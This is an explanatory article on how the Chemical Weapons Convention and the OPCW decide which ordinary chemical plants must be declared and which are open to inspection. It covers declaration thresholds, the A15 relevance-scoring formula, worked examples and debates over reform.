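# How the Chemical Weapons Convention decides which ordinary chemical plants to declare and inspect

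## Why ordinary chemical plants fall under a weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members, or States Parties; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members not parties to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty. As part of this work, its inspectors visit factories that make solvents, drugs or pesticides and have never made a weapon.

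### The ban and the bodies behind it

Under Article I, a State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do these things. The ban applies even in retaliation and in civil war. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The drafters chose this wording to cover agents that nobody had yet invented. Under this definition, a chemical that is lawful feedstock in one factory can be a banned weapon in another.

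Three bodies run the OPCW. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which adopts the programme and budget and so determines how many inspections the organisation can afford. The Executive Council, made up of 41 States Parties, meets several times a year and governs between the Conference's sessions. The Technical Secretariat is the staff, under a Director-General. It receives countries' declarations, selects sites and sends the inspectors. States Parties debate the details of industry inspections in the Industry Cluster, a set of informal consultations in The Hague. For example, two ambassadors whom the Council had appointed to lead consultations recommended a more precise way of choosing plants. The Council noted their report, and the Director-General then announced the new method in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011).

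### Three lists, and a category without one

The treaty's Annex on Chemicals lists chemicals in three schedules. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide by India's National Authority for the treaty (NACWC), they were chosen based on toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use, including sulfur mustard and the nerve agents. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, a mustard precursor that is also used as a solvent in inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a former battlefield gas that is now a raw material for many ordinary products. Stricter schedules have lower thresholds for inspection. The threshold is 10 kilograms a year for the most tightly controlled part of Schedule 2 and 200 tonnes a year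 for Schedule 3.

Lists of chemicals leave a gap, because a government that wanted a nerve agent could convert a plant that did not handle any listed chemicals. Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, the rulebook for declarations and inspections, therefore adds a fourth category, the "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). These sites come under the treaty because of what they could make. The UK National Authority (UKNA) guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, attributes their relevance to "versatile production capabilities". OPCW (2012) gave much the same reason when its inspectors reached their thousandth such site, a plant in France, saying that the configuration and complexity of the processes could allow conversion to weapons production.

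### What makes a plant convertible

How easily a plant can switch to making another chemical depends partly on its equipment. In a batch plant, operators load a vessel with reactants, let the reaction run, then empty and clean the vessel before starting again with the same recipe or a different one. Drug and pesticide makers often work this way because they sell many products in modest amounts. In a continuous plant, reactants flow in and product flows out around the clock through pipes and vessels sized for one reaction, so making a different chemical usually means rebuilding much of the plant.

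Many of the reactions that lead to warfare agents involve substances that would corrode ordinary steel. The treaty's examples of specialized equipment for weapons plants therefore include items "made of high-nickel alloys or other special corrosion-resistant material", along with special air filtering and containment enclosures. Many lawful manufacturers also own corrosion-resistant reactors, either lined with glass or made of nickel alloys such as Hastelloy. Inspectors commonly ask about the number and capacity of these reactors, so UKNA advises firms to have the figures ready.

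Staff at some ordinary plants also already know some of the relevant chemistry. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard contains sulfur. A plant that makes organophosphorus insecticides has chemists, suppliers and safety routines for at least some of the elements that a weapons programme would need. Part IX therefore singles out plants that work with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis links this emphasis to the elements found in warfare agents, and attributes the more detailed reporting on these plants to the greater risk they pose.

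By the same reasoning, a huge plant with a single product matters less. The treaty leaves out sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, on the grounds that they are unlikely to be suitable for weapons work. The Secretariat's scoring formula also gives less weight to sites that produce more than 10,000 tonnes a year than to sites in the band below. The Director-General's 2011 note does not explain why, but the most likely reason is that very large output suggests a dedicated, continuous process.

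The treaty covers ordinary plants because of their equipment and know-how, but a declaration gives little more than a site's identity, its main activities, how many plants it has and roughly how much they make. It does not describe the reactors. UKNA warns companies that an inspection team arrives with "little, if any, knowledge" of the site's manufacturing processes. Whoever chooses which sites to inspect therefore has to guess how versatile they are from indirect signs.

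### The compromise and the delayed start

Some of the countries that negotiated the treaty wanted routine inspections at every facility capable of making weapons chemicals, to deter secret production. Others wanted these facilities left out because they feared the burden on their chemical industries and doubted that anyone could identify the right plants.

The negotiators agreed that countries would have to list the more significant sites as soon as the treaty bound them. Routine inspections would start later, at the beginning of the fourth year after entry into force, unless the Conference decided otherwise at its regular session in the third year. The delay left time to complete the lists and let the new inspectorate begin with the facilities that posed the greater risk. Some countries wrote the delay into law. The Australian Government (1994), for example, barred international inspections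 of these facilities until at least the third anniversary of the treaty's entry into force.

Inspections under Part IX were to begin unless the Conference decided otherwise, which favoured the states that wanted them. The Conference made no such decision, and inspections began in 2000.

The early declarations were useful in the meantime because they put sites on record for a possible challenge inspection. This separate procedure lets one State Party ask the OPCW to examine any location in another, declared or not, at about 12 hours' notice. According to UKNA, no State Party has ever requested one. In practice, then, an OCPF has had to expect only routine OPCW inspections.

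### Four definitions

The legal terms come from Part I of the Verification Annex, which the US government publishes on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

A *plant* is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building that holds one or more production units, together with supporting facilities such as storage and a control laboratory. A *plant site* is one or more plants under one operational control, with shared infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, waste treatment and warehouses. A company with three production buildings behind one fence has one plant site with three plants. If a second company rents a building inside the same fence and runs it independently, that building is not part of the first company's site. Countries declare plant sites and the OPCW selects them for inspection, but much of what makes a site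 interesting depends on its individual plants.

A *discrete organic chemical* (DOC) is any carbon compound, except carbon's oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates, that chemists can identify by name, structural formula (if known) and registry number (if assigned). The definition excludes carbon dioxide and limestone but includes acetone, aspirin and a vast number of other industrial products. Part IX deals with *unscheduled* DOCs, which are on none of the three lists.

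A *PSF chemical* is an unscheduled DOC that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Examples are the insecticide malathion, which contains phosphorus and sulfur, and the antidepressant fluoxetine, which contains fluorine. One atom of any of these elements is enough, so the category includes many chemicals that do not closely resemble nerve agents.

### From declaration to visit

The process has four steps. Each year, the State Party *declares* its plant sites above certain tonnages. The Secretariat *scores* each site's relevance to the treaty, using the declaration and the record of past inspections. The current formula gives what is called the A15 score. The Secretariat then *draws* sites by a weighted lottery, with odds that depend on the score and on how the sites are spread among countries. Finally, a team *inspects* the chosen site.

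The middle two steps matter so much because inspectors can visit very few of these sites. OPCW (2011) reported that inspectors visited 125 OCPFs in 2010, or 3 per cent of those open to inspection, compared with 41 per cent of Schedule 1 facilities, 25 per cent of Schedule 2 plant sites and 7 per cent of Schedule 3 plant sites. In early 2012, nearly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide were open to inspection, and about 85 per cent of them, or some 4,250, were OCPFs. At 125 visits a year, with no site visited twice, visiting them all would have taken about 34 years.

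### What inspectors do at a selected site

Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the visit two aims. The general aim is to verify that activities at the site are consistent with the declaration. The particular aim is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, and especially that none are being produced, apart from the small amounts the treaty allows for purposes such as medical research. According to the US analysis, this means inspectors should focus more on the site's capability to make Schedule 1 chemicals than on its ordinary organic output.

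The Secretariat must notify the State Party at least 120 hours before the team reaches the site, compared with 48 hours for Schedule 2 sites. Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. Company staff open the visit with a briefing. The OPCW recommends that they state, for each plant, whether production is batch or continuous, whether the equipment is dedicated or multipurpose, and what materials it is made of, since the declaration does not include these details. The inspection may last no more than 24 hours, excluding briefings, unless both sides agree to extend it.

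To check the declaration, inspectors compare batch sheets and production records with the declared output for the previous calendar year. To check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, they ask for a complete list of the chemicals on site and walk through production plants, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment areas. They also look at vapour detectors, air filters, high-security fencing and the medicines in the first-aid room. These help show whether the staff could handle something far more poisonous than the declared product, though they reveal little about tonnage. The team may also take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but it needs the host country's consent to send them to an outside laboratory.

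The inspection focuses on the plants that make unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (DOCs), particularly those containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (PSF plants). Even there, the host country has a right to "managed access", meaning it can negotiate what inspectors see. Staff may, for example, cover sensitive equipment or limit how many inspectors enter a room. The treaty guarantees access to specified areas at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants, but to none at an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). Inspectors need the host country's agreement to see records or other parts of the site.

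These powers are weak on paper, but refusing inspectors has consequences. If inspectors cannot confirm the absence of Schedule 1 production because records are missing or they are denied access, they can record an "uncertainty". UKNA describes this finding as very rare and as a signal to every other State Party that the country may not be complying. A lesser finding, the "issue requiring further attention", covers matters such as an undeclared plant and obliges the country to correct its declaration. It arises mostly at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites.

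The usual discrepancies at OCPFs are smaller, such as the wrong address, number of plants, production range or product code. These errors still matter because the last three items are used to calculate the A15 score. The Director-General warned in a 2011 note that inaccurate declarations can lead inspectors to an irrelevant site or one that was never open to inspection.

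## Deciding whether a site must be declared

A site manager first compares last year's output with the treaty's rules and reports to the national authority, which sends a declaration to the Technical Secretariat. The random selection for routine inspections includes only declared sites, so a factory that should have been declared but was not cannot be selected.

Under Part IX, the manager has five questions to answer. Is the product a discrete organic chemical (DOC)? Is it absent from all three schedules? Did the site make it by synthesis? Does an exemption cover the site? Did last year's output exceed either of two tonnages? The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), which the Secretariat revised in January 2022, gives the most detailed guidance. The Handbook is not binding, and countries disagree about the question of synthesis.

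### Which substances count

Most identifiable carbon compounds are discrete organic chemicals (DOCs). In May 1997 the Conference of the States Parties specified that the excluded oxides and sulfides of carbon are carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, carbon disulfide and carbonyl sulfide. It also excluded compounds made only of carbon and a metal, such as calcium carbide. The definition still covers some substances that chemists usually treat as inorganic, such as sodium cyanide. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2013) give potassium cyanide and silver cyanate as further examples.

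Firms often make the opposite mistake with sulfuric acid and phosphoric acid. Neither contains carbon, so neither is a DOC, but both can look like PSF chemicals (DOCs that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine) because one contains sulfur and the other phosphorus.

The 1997 decision also excluded polymers, which are long chains of a repeating unit, and oligomers, which are short ones. Both are excluded even if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The UK government explains that polymers do not meet the "discrete" part of the definition. A batch of polymer usually contains chains of many different lengths, so it has no single structure to identify.

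Monomers, the small molecules that link up to form a polymer, do count. For example, the non-stick coating PTFE is a polymer made from tetrafluoroethylene, a gas that contains fluorine. A company that makes the gas has produced a PSF chemical and must count it, even if it sells only the finished PTFE. If it buys the gas instead, it has nothing to declare for the process of turning it into PTFE.

States Parties have not agreed on how long a chain must be to count as an oligomer. The OPCW recommends a minimum of three repeating units, but advises countries to treat a three-unit molecule that cannot grow further as a DOC.

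### Chemicals on the schedules

A chemical on one of the three schedules comes under a different part of the Verification Annex, with its own tonnages and forms. Phosphorus compounds need careful checking because one entry in Schedule 2 covers a whole family. It applies where a phosphorus atom is bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atom. The group must have nothing substituted onto it, but the rest of the molecule can vary widely. The insecticide malathion falls outside this family because its phosphorus is bonded only to oxygen and sulfur.

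One site may need several declarations. If a plant makes a Schedule 3 chemical in spring and an unscheduled DOC in autumn, the country must declare the plant under both Part VIII and Part IX, and the autumn output counts towards the Part IX total. A plant does not count as making both if the DOC is only an early intermediate in making the Schedule 3 chemical.

### Made by synthesis

The treaty defines production as forming a chemical through a chemical reaction. Many companies that would call themselves pesticide or drug producers do not meet this definition, because they buy the active ingredient and mix it into a product for sale. The OPCW lists declarations from such companies as a common error. Under the UK guidance, extraction, purification, distillation, filtration and blending also do not count as production.

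Biological processes are the disputed case. Manufacturers increasingly make chemicals with microbes or with enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells. In December 1997 the Conference decided that production of a *scheduled* chemical includes production by biochemical or biologically mediated reactions. The decision did not cover unscheduled DOCs, for which Part IX uses the phrase "produced by synthesis".

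The UK government reads the phrase narrowly. Its guidance excludes chemicals "produced biologically" and names fermentation among the processes that do not count as production. For example, a British plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of ethanol a year from ethene, a petrochemical gas, must count all of it, while a plant that ferments the same amount from sugar counts none, although the molecule and its registry number are the same.

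A working group set up by the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, examined the question. Its report, *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), noted that States Parties had adopted different practices because the phrase was open to interpretation. After reviewing the phrase's history, the group concluded that it should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance", a view the Board had already endorsed in September 2012.

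One argument for the broad reading is that the industry is changing. In the late 1980s, negotiators discussing production concentrated on the processes that states had used to make warfare agents, although companies were already making a substantial number of chemicals biologically. The group cited an estimate that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production volume by 2020, and it expected a significant share of the plants involved to make more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year. Under the narrow reading, a company could stop declaring a plant by changing its process, even if it still sold the same product.

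The main difficulty with the broad reading is that it would also cover breweries and biofuel plants. The group accepted that there might be scientific grounds for exempting them. Without an exemption, they would join the pool of sites randomly chosen for inspection. Only a small percentage of sites are already inspected each year, and each visit to a brewery would mean one fewer to a plant with more relevant equipment.

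The group could not say how easily a fermentation plant could switch to making weapons chemicals, and advised the Secretariat to study the question. It judged that biotechnology was then of limited use for making scheduled chemicals, partly because scaling up a new biological process takes so much money and time. It was less confident that this held for toxins that kill in microgram doses, since a weapons programme would need only small amounts. The broad reading of "synthesis" is therefore easier to defend as an interpretation of the word than as a way to find plants that could be converted to weapons production.

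The question was still on the Board's agenda at its twenty-fourth session, which included an item on the Secretariat's activities on "production by synthesis". In the 2022 revision of the Handbook, the definition of production still mentions biological reactions only for scheduled chemicals. The manager of a fermentation plant therefore has to follow the national rule, so a plant in one country may be on the OPCW's list while an identical plant in another country is not.

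### Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives

Under Part IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the list "shall not include plant sites that exclusively produced explosives or hydrocarbons". A hydrocarbon contains only carbon and hydrogen, and the Conference decided in 1997 that the term covers molecules of any size. According to the same Web site's analysis, the drafters wanted to leave out the petrochemical, conventional munitions and rocket fuel industries.

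The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, which applies to a whole site and does not change the status of the chemicals made there. Toluene, for example, is both a hydrocarbon and a DOC. The country leaves a site that makes only toluene off the list, but the site loses the exemption once it synthesises any other DOC. The toluene then counts towards the site's total, and the plant that makes it counts towards the number of plants. The OPCW sets no minimum for the other chemical, so a few tonnes of a solvent can bring a petrochemical complex into the count.

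The OPCW has found that some national authorities and plant staff believed that hydrocarbons and explosives were never DOCs, so they declared too few plants or chose the wrong production range.

The exemption for explosives is harder to justify than the one for hydrocarbons. Makers of TNT treat toluene with concentrated nitric and sulfuric acids, so they need equipment that resists corrosion. Their staff know how to work with dangerous materials, and their plants often have high fences and military customers. These are some of the features that make other chemical plants relevant to the treaty.

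The US analysis gives only a general reason for exempting explosives plants, which is that they are unlikely to be suitable for weapons work. One possible reply to the objection is that making TNT adds nitrogen to a molecule, whereas making sarin or VX requires phosphorus chemistry, which an explosives maker may have no experience with. Another is that an explosives site loses its exemption if it starts making other organic chemicals. Neither reply covers a government that secretly converts a site producing only explosives. That site would not be subject to routine inspections under Part IX, though another State Party could still request a challenge inspection.

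### The two declaration triggers

A country must declare a site that meets either of these conditions for the previous calendar year:

- the site produced by synthesis more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled DOCs in total; or
- at least one plant on the site produced by synthesis more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical.

For the 200-tonne trigger, the manager adds up the tonnage of all unscheduled DOCs made by every plant on the site. PSF chemicals count because they are a kind of DOC. The OPCW reports that several firms or authorities have left them out, apparently because they thought these chemicals were a separate class.

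The 30-tonne trigger applies separately to each PSF chemical at each plant. A plant that makes 20 tonnes each of two PSF chemicals does not reach it, and a site where two plants each make 20 tonnes of the same PSF chemical does not reach it either.

Both triggers use the weight of the chemical itself, so a site that makes 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution counts 7.8 tonnes. Schedules 2 and 3 have exemptions for weak mixtures, but Part IX has none, so even a very dilute DOC adds to the total.

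### How to count intermediates

Many products take several reactions to make, and the chemicals formed along the way, called intermediates, are often DOCs too. The Conference's 1997 decision sets out how to count them towards the site total. If all the steps take place in one plant, the manager counts only the final product. If the final product is not a DOC, as with a polymer, the manager counts the last intermediate that is a DOC. If one plant makes an intermediate and a second plant on the same site turns it into another DOC, the manager counts both amounts.

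Whether a site must be declared can therefore depend on its layout. Suppose a company makes 100 tonnes of an intermediate and turns it all into 120 tonnes of product. If both steps take place in one plant, the total is 120 tonnes and the site falls below the 200-tonne threshold. If the steps take place in two plants, the total is 220 tonnes and the country must declare the site.

The OPCW describes confusion over how many plants a site has as one of the most common problems in these declarations. The treaty distinguishes a plant from a *unit*, which is the set of equipment needed to make, process or consume a chemical. The OPCW advises that a building with several sets of equipment is generally one plant with several units, and that one plant may occupy several connected buildings.

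The UK government covers some further cases:

- **Stored on site:** if an intermediate goes into a warehouse on the site and later returns to the same plant, the company counts only the final DOC.
- **Stored elsewhere:** if the intermediate goes to storage off the site, the company must count it, because OPCW inspectors cannot check what happens to it there.
- **Partly sold:** if the company draws off some of the intermediate for sale during production, it counts the amount sold.
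- **Waste:** by-products do not count unless the company isolates them for sale or another use.

One of the British rules leaves a small gap. A company may store an intermediate in December, intending to use it in the same plant, and then sell it in January. Under the guidance, the company should not declare the intermediate, because the company did not make it in the year of the sale. The intermediate then appears in neither year's total.

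### When a declared site is open to inspection

Part IX has a separate threshold for inspections. Under paragraph 9, a declared site is open to inspection if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled DOCs in total, or if it has a PSF plant that made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical.

The US analysis points out that the second group adds nothing to the first. PSF chemicals are DOCs, so a site with more than 200 tonnes of one also has more than 200 tonnes of DOCs in total. According to the analysis, the drafters included the second group to make clear that 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical triggers a declaration but not an inspection. It describes the low declaration trigger as a confidence-building measure.

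In practice, a site is open to inspection if its total DOC output exceeds 200 tonnes, whatever the mix of chemicals. A site that makes 150 tonnes of a PSF chemical and 60 tonnes of acetone can be inspected because its total is 210 tonnes. A site that makes only 150 tonnes of a PSF chemical must be declared, but the Secretariat cannot select it for inspection.

### Four worked cases

The table applies the rules to four sites. None of them makes a scheduled chemical, and each has only the output shown.

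| Site and yearly output | DOC total | Largest output of one PSF chemical at one plant | Declared? | Open to inspection? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Refinery: 2 million tonnes of hydrocarbons made by synthesis | 2,000,000 t | 0 t | No, exempt | No |
| The same refinery, plus 250 tonnes of an alcohol | 2,000,250 t | 0 t | Yes | Yes |
| Pesticide plant: 40 tonnes of one organophosphorus compound | 40 t | 40 t | Yes | No |
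| Site with six PSF chemicals, 25 tonnes of each | 150 t | 25 t | No | No |

The first refinery produces far more than 200 tonnes of DOCs but is exempt because they are all hydrocarbons. Its other outputs are not DOCs, so they do not affect the exemption. For example, removing sulfur from fuel produces hydrogen sulfide, which contains no carbon, and burning fuel produces carbon dioxide, which the definition of a DOC excludes.

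The second refinery also has a plant that made 250 tonnes of isopropanol, an alcohol used as a solvent. Isopropanol contains oxygen, so it is not a hydrocarbon, and the 250 tonnes alone exceed the 200-tonne trigger. Because the site has lost its exemption, its declaration must also include its 2 million tonnes of hydrocarbons. These put the site in the highest production range, above 10,000 tonnes, even though it must be declared only because of the isopropanol.

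The pesticide plant is on the list only because of the 30-tonne trigger. Governments were interested in this type of plant early on and held trial inspections at organophosphorus pesticide plants in the late 1980s, according to *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections* (Mathews 2008). Under the final rules, this plant is too small for a routine inspection. It would not need to be declared if the 40 tonnes were a solution containing 70 per cent of the compound, because only 28 tonnes would count.

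The fourth site makes almost four times as much PSF material as the pesticide plant but does not have to be declared. The 30-tonne threshold applies to each chemical separately, and none of the site's six products exceeds it. Together they come to less than 200 tonnes. Yet a site that switches between six such products may well have more adaptable equipment and more varied expertise than a plant with one product.

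If the fourth site expanded to nine PSF chemicals at 25 tonnes each, it would make 225 tonnes in total. The country would have to declare the site, and the Secretariat could select it for inspection. The declaration would still report no PSF plants, because that term covers only plants that make more than 30 tonnes of an individual PSF chemical. No figure on the form would show that the site's entire output contained phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

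### National guidance

Each country has to turn these rules into duties for companies. In the United Kingdom, the national authority sends the company a notice under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the company must return an electronic declaration by a set date. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is an offence, as is knowingly giving false information.

The US analysis also distinguishes between a site-wide total and a test of one plant. India's National Authority encourages the officials who escort inspectors to become familiar with the OPCW's Declarations Handbook, so that they use the same explanations as the Secretariat.

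During the negotiations, many countries worried about having to compile a complete list and about breaching the treaty if they missed a site. Part IX therefore lets a country ask the Secretariat for help. If doubts about the list remain, the country and the Secretariat are to resolve them by consulting each other, but other States Parties keep the right to request a challenge inspection.

### Late and mistaken declarations

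Countries must update their lists within 90 days of the start of each year, based on the previous year's production. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, they must also declare the activities they expect in the coming year, but Part IX does not require this. If a plant starts making a PSF chemical in January 2027, its country may not have to declare it until the end of March 2028, almost 15 months later.

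Delays also occur when a site stops production. Some national authorities left a closed site out of their annual update, believing that this would remove it from the list. The Secretariat takes a missing update to mean that nothing has changed, so it kept the site on the list and sometimes sent inspectors there. In 2008 it recommended that countries replace their whole list every year. Most did, and the OPCW reports that annual replacements now cover 99 per cent of these sites on average. Late updates have caused fewer unnecessary inspections since then.

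A site can also be on the list because someone misread the rules. The OPCW attributes a large proportion of unnecessary inspections at these sites to such errors, including declarations from companies that only mix chemicals or make polymers from purchased monomers. The Secretariat can sometimes spot the mistake from the declaration, but the form requires so little information that inspectors usually discover it only when they arrive.

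If the Secretariat can't tell whether a site is open to inspection because of an error or gap in a country's declaration, it asks the country to clarify. It sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the Executive Council if it has no reply after 90 days.

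## Scoring a site's relevance from its declaration

The A15 score, which affects a site's chance of being randomly selected for inspection, has five factors. Four come from the country's declaration and the fifth from the date of the last inspection, so the score depends heavily on the information requested on the declaration form.

### What the form contains

A country fills in one Form 4.1 for each site, following the guidance in the OPCW's Declarations Handbook. The first half identifies the site by name, operator and location. The second half describes what the site produced in the previous calendar year:

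- one or more product group codes for its main activities;
- a range for its total output of unscheduled DOCs (200 to 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes);
- the approximate number of plants that made these chemicals;
- the number of PSF plants, and how many of them fall into each of four output ranges;
- whether the site made more than 200 tonnes of any single PSF chemical.

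The product group codes are three-digit numbers that the OPCW adapted from the Standard International Trade Classification, a United Nations system for trade statistics. Code 512, for example, covers alcohols and phenols, and code 541 covers pharmaceutical products. Because the system classifies goods, a code indicates only roughly what a site makes and does not directly show how.

Countries do not have to name the chemicals on the form. They also do not have to state whether production is batch or continuous, or whether the equipment is dedicated to one product or can make many. They may attach further details, and some volunteer the chemicals' names.

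Declarations for scheduled chemicals are more detailed than those for OCPFs. For Schedule 3 sites, countries give the name and registry number of each chemical. For Schedule 2 plants, they must also state whether the plant is dedicated or multipurpose, as India's National Authority explains in *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. The equipment at an OCPF is the main reason for inspecting it, but the Secretariat has to infer what equipment is there from tonnages and trade codes.

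### The formula

The Director-General published the current formula in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011):

**A15 = N¹·⁵ × M × G × P × A**

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants making unscheduled DOCs, including PSF plants | The number itself, raised to the power 1.5 |
| M | The site's yearly output of these chemicals | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
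| G | Product group codes | 1 for codes 511–513, 524, 531–533, 551, 553, 554, 562, 592, 593 and 597; 3 for codes 514, 516, 522, 523, 525, 571–575, 579, 581–583, 598 and 599; 7 for codes 515, 541, 542 and 591 |
| P | Presence of PSF plants | 1 if there are none; 7 if there is at least one |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was no inspection in the previous 10 years; otherwise the year of the planned inspection minus the year of the last one, divided by 10 |

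**Number of plants (N).** Raising N to the power of 1.5 makes the score rise faster than the number of plants. Two plants count as 2.8, four as 8 and ten as about 32. The Director-General gave no reason for this, but a site with many plants has more equipment to convert and more places to hide a conversion.

N also counts plants that make hydrocarbons if the site has lost its exemption by making something else. Suppose a refinery has ten hydrocarbon plants and one small plant that makes isopropanol. Its N is 11, and it scores about 36 even if every other factor is 1. A drug factory with one plant, 5,000 tonnes of output and no PSF chemicals scores only 21. The refinery ranks higher because of plants that the negotiators considered unlikely to be suitable for weapons work.

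The production range factor (M) rises to 3 in the middle range and falls back to 1 at 10,000 tonnes, probably because very large output suggests a dedicated, continuous process. The factor may be low for small sites because their capacity is limited.

The weakness is that M depends on the output of the whole site. A company might run four versatile batch plants that together make 5,000 tonnes, then add a fifth plant that makes 15,000 tonnes of a single solvent. The batch plants are as easy to convert as before, but M drops from 3 to 1. Although the extra plant raises N, the site's score falls by more than half.

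**Product group (G).** Codes 541 and 542 cover drug ingredients and finished medicines, including veterinary ones. Code 591 covers insecticides, weedkillers, fungicides and disinfectants. Code 515 now covers sulfonamides and most heterocyclic compounds, whose molecules have a ring containing at least one atom other than carbon. Many drugs and pesticides contain such rings. These industries often use batch equipment and switch between products, so a G of 7 gives their sites some credit for versatility that the form does not record.

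The Director-General's note has no rule for scoring a site that lists several codes with different G values. This gap matters because the OPCW advises sites with many main activities to list every code that applies. If a site makes both an alcohol and a drug ingredient, its score could differ by a factor of seven depending on which code the Secretariat uses.

**PSF plants (P).** One PSF plant multiplies the score by seven, and further PSF plants do not increase P. The formula does not use the four output ranges for PSF plants or the question about 200 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. A plant that makes 31 tonnes of one fluorine compound therefore has the same effect on P as ten plants that make thousands of tonnes of organophosphorus pesticides. The site described earlier, with nine PSF chemicals at 25 tonnes each, gets a P of 1.

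**Last inspection (A).** A site inspected in 2021 would have an A of 0.1 for 2022 and regain its full score by 2031. Sites already inspected compete only with each other in the draw, so this factor mainly favours those that have waited longest. In 2019 the Secretariat changed the selection method to further reduce the odds of a second visit soon after the first.

### Four scores

| Site | N¹·⁵ | M | G | P | A | A15 score |
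|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One plant, 500 tonnes, no PSF plant, code with G = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four plants, one of them PSF, 5,000 tonnes, code with G = 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1,176 |
| The same four plants at 20,000 tonnes | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 392 |
| The 5,000-tonne site, inspected three years earlier | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.3 | about 353 |

The first site has the lowest score possible for a site that has not been inspected recently. A site with one plant can score at most 147, so any site with a higher score has more than one plant.

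In its annual reports, the Secretariat classes scores below 10 as low relevance, from 10 up to 100 as medium, and 100 or more as high. A one-plant site reaches the high band only if M is 3 and both G and P are 7. A mid-sized drug maker with no PSF plant needs three plants to reach the high band, and a mid-sized alcohol maker with no PSF plant needs eleven.

According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), 22 per cent of inspectable sites were in the high band in 2022. The Secretariat also ranks each country's uninspected sites and divides them into thirds. The median score was 55 in the top thirds, 9 in the middle thirds and 1 in the bottom thirds. Uninspected sites cannot score below 1, so roughly half or more of those in the bottom thirds had the same minimum score, although their equipment may differ a great deal.

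### The proposal to declare processes and equipment

A site scores 1 if it has one plant, makes 500 tonnes of alcohols a year and produces no PSF chemicals. One such site might run a continuous process that can make only one product. Another might make a dozen alcohols to order in corrosion-resistant batch reactors, and it would get the same score despite being much easier to convert.

In June 2008 the Secretariat sent the Executive Council two papers on improving OCPF declarations. One proposed adding questions to the form about whether production was batch or continuous and whether plants were dedicated or multipurpose. The other described voluntary steps that would not require a new form. States Parties began consultations that November.

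The main argument for the new questions is that the answers give the Secretariat direct information about features it can otherwise only estimate with the formula. Inspectors can get this information in the opening briefing, but by then the Secretariat has already chosen the site.

At a meeting in February 2009, States Parties discussed the extra work for national authorities and companies and asked for clearer definitions. The definitions would have needed some care because one site may have both batch and continuous plants, and a single answer for the whole site could hide the plant most relevant to the Convention. A company may also use a versatile batch reactor to make the same product all year.

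The United States supported the aim but doubted that the change would help, according to the US State Department's *CWC* (2009), a leaked cable instructing the US delegation in The Hague. After consulting the American chemical industry, the department was reluctant to make a permanent change with unclear benefits. It had examined the seven US sites that inspectors visited in 2008 and concluded that the new questions would not have led them to more relevant sites (batch or multipurpose sites).

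The delegation was to ask the Secretariat for an unclassified study of all 118 OCPF inspections that year. The study would show each group's relevance under the existing score alongside its equipment and type of process.

Seven sites are too few to settle the question, especially since they were chosen by lottery. The larger study would have been a better test. If high-scoring sites nearly always had batch or multipurpose equipment and low-scoring sites rarely did, the existing score would already distinguish most versatile sites from the rest. If many low-scoring sites had versatile equipment, there would be a strong case for new questions. Either way, the study would have covered only inspected sites, so it could not have counted the versatile plants that inspectors had missed.

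The proposal also risked becoming tied to a dispute among Western countries over when to declare weak mixtures of certain Schedule 2 chemicals. The US State Department noted a recent sign that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, might use this dispute to block wider verification of OCPFs.

The 2022 version of Form 4.1 contains neither of the proposed questions, but the voluntary steps had more success. Most countries now replace their whole list of sites each year. The OPCW has also revised its advice on product group codes and now recommends codes for the chemicals that make a site declarable, whereas sites previously used codes for their final products.

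Choosing the right code can lower a site's score. For example, a company that makes tetrafluoroethylene and turns it into non-stick coating might once have declared code 573, for polymers, which has a G of 3. Tetrafluoroethylene belongs under code 511, which has a G of 1. Switching to code 511 cuts the score by two-thirds without any change at the plant.

### How A14 became A15

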